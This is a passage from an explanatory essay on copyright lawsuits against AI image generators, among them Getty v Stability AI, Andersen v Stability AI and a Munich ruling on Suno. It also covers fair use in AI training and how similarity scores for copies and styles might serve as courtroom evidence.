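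Getty did win a small part of its trade mark claim. Some early versions of Stable Diffusion produced pictures with garbled Getty or iStock watermarks, and the judge found that a few of these infringed. The watermarks are partial copies. The same mark appears on a great many otherwise unrelated training pictures, so the model learned to reproduce the mark without the picture underneath.

The copyright ruling may be overturned. In December 2025 the judge gave Getty permission to appeal, on the grounds that the appeal had a real prospect of success and that no court had considered the question before (High Court of Justice, *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*, 2025). Pinsent Masons reported in 2026 that Getty was about to argue the appeal, and there seems to be no ruling yet.

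If Getty wins, whether a model memorized images or styles could become irrelevant to this kind of claim. Getty's reading depends on how a developer made the model, so a model that had learned only general patterns from unlicensed pictures could also count as an infringing copy. The practical effect might still be limited. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) points out that only the downloadable version of the model enters Britain. The web version runs on servers abroad, so a developer could perhaps avoid liability by offering only that version.

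In a 2026 case about music, the Munich regional court took a different view of memorization. It found that the song generator Suno had infringed the copyright in six compositions, partly because the model itself contained reproductions of them. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the court compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which also loses some detail, and says that this directly contradicts the Getty ruling. The courts' reasoning does differ, but their results are easier to reconcile, because the Munich court had evidence that the songs could be recovered from the model, and Getty offered no such evidence about its pictures.

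### The "compressed copies" theory

The artists in *Andersen v. Stability AI* claim that their pictures are inside the model, and originally called them "compressed copies". In October 2023, Judge Orrick let Andersen's claim of direct infringement against Stability AI proceed. Loeb & Loeb's *Andersen v Stability AI Ltd* (2023) lists the allegation of compressed copies among his reasons, though Knowing Machines' *Andersen v Stability AI* notes that he also told the artists to support the theory with plausible facts.

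The plaintiffs filed a new complaint with more artists, including Rutkowski, and added Runway as a defendant. In August 2024 the judge allowed the theory to proceed at that stage even if the model holds the works only as "algorithmic or mathematical representations", according to the order as quoted in Loeb & Loeb's *Andersen v Stability* (2024).

The artists' new complaint cited research showing that models sometimes reproduce training pictures. It also cited a remark by Stability AI's founder, Emad Mostaque, that the company had compressed 100,000 gigabytes of pictures into a two-gigabyte file that could recreate any of them. The artists used this to argue in California that the model stores all the pictures, although almost the same ratio had helped lawyers in London to show that it stores none. The extraction studies support neither claim, because they found that models can reproduce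 some training pictures but not that they can reproduce all of them.

The 2024 order addressed whether the claims were plausible, not whether they were true. Stability AI calls the copies a glitch, and the artists say the model produces them by design. The judge left that question for "a later date", according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2024), a blog that follows AI lawsuits.

In September 2026, Judge Orrick again postponed the hearing on whether the artists can sue on behalf of a larger class and whether he can decide any of the claims without a trial. PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026) gives the new date as 29 September 2027. The first expert reports are due on 8 December 2026, and there is no trial date.

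The rarity of exact copies could affect whether the artists can sue as a class. If they have to show that Stable Diffusion contains each person's pictures, the evidence will probably differ from one artist to the next, and experts may find nothing for most of them. Copying during training is easier to prove for all the artists at once.

This lawsuit also concerns style, but mostly outside copyright. The artists are suing Midjourney under the Lanham Act, the US trade mark statute, which also prohibits false endorsement. They object to a list of about 4,700 artists' names that Midjourney's founder shared as styles the generator could imitate. They also argue that some of them have a recognisable look that the law should protect as it does a product's distinctive design. The judge also let these claims proceed in 2024.

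### Lawsuits over training

Developers copy pictures when they download them and feed them to the training program. In the United States, their main defence is fair use, which allows some copying without permission. Courts weigh the purpose of the use, the nature of the original, how much was copied and the effect on the original's market.

If training on unlicensed pictures is not fair use, a developer could be liable even if its model only ever produces new pictures in new styles. If such training is fair use, an artist has to rely on claims about the outputs or the model, and for those claims the difference between a copy and a style matters a great deal.

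US courts have not settled the question for image generators. Two federal judges in California ruled in June 2025 that training language models on books was fair use in the cases before them. In September 2026, a federal appeals court upheld a ruling that it was not fair use for Ross Intelligence to copy legal material from Thomson Reuters to build its training data (Music Business Worldwide, *US appeals court rejects ‘fair use’ defense over AI training*, 2026). Ross used the material for a legal research tool that competed with Thomson Reuters' own. Artists can argue that an image generator competes with them in a similar way, and developers can reply that Ross's tool, unlike an image generator, did not create anything new.

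Style imitation could matter most through its effect on the market, which two California judges disagreed about. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, William Alsup compared the authors' fear of competing books to a complaint about teaching schoolchildren to write well. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Vince Chhabria thought that a flood of competing works could defeat fair use in many cases, but that the authors suing Meta had presented too little evidence of one.

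The US Copyright Office sided with the broader view in a report on training, released in a pre-publication version in May 2025. It accepted that copyright doesn't protect style as such, but argued that a court may count the harm when a model floods the market with works of the same kind as its training data, including works in a similar style. It acknowledged that this argument was untested. The Office took a position between Getty's and Stability AI's on whether a model's weights are copies, saying that this depends on whether the model has retained substantial protected expression from the work in question.

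Under this approach, an imitation would not infringe by itself, but a large number of imitations could help show that the training was unlawful. The artists would need evidence that buyers choose the imitations over their work, and the existing studies of freelancers don't show this.

### What a score can prove

Suppose a living illustrator finds three outputs from a model trained on her pictures. The table shows roughly how a US court would treat each one.

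| Output | Likely scores | Use as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A near-duplicate of her dragon | High copy score, high style score | Strong evidence of copying, and of infringement if no defence applies |
| Her dragon's head on a different body in a new landscape | Copy score may fall below the usual cut-off | Could infringe if the head is original and important enough |
| A tractor in her style | Low copy score, high style score | Shows resemblance; may help with market harm or a trade mark claim |

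A near-duplicate is good evidence of copying because coincidence rarely produces one, as Majhi and Bagchi's baseline test showed. A high SSCD score, together with a record of the picture in the training data, is strong evidence that the model copied it. But SSCD doesn't distinguish the parts of a picture that the law protects from the parts it doesn't. It can give a high score for a shared layout that no one owns, or a low score when the model has copied a small but distinctive part.

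It also matters who generated the picture. The extraction studies show that a model can reproduce training images, but not whether its customers have used it to do so. Getty lost part of its trade mark claim because it had no evidence that any user in Britain had generated a watermark with the newer models.

Style scores are easier to challenge. An expert for the developer could cite Frochte's evidence that CSD misattributes some artists' genuine works. The illustrator's lawyers could use DeepMatch instead, but they would have to retrain it on her work and, ideally, on that of her closest rivals. Verma's team have suggested that their imitation threshold could support copyright claims, but an average over hundreds of artists is weak evidence of whether a model learned from her.

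Even a perfect style score would not establish infringement under current law, because a new picture does not infringe merely by resembling an artist's work in general. Under a right like the one Adobe proposed, the most useful evidence might be a log showing that the user typed the illustrator's name, because it would reveal the user's intent, which cannot be determined by comparing pictures.
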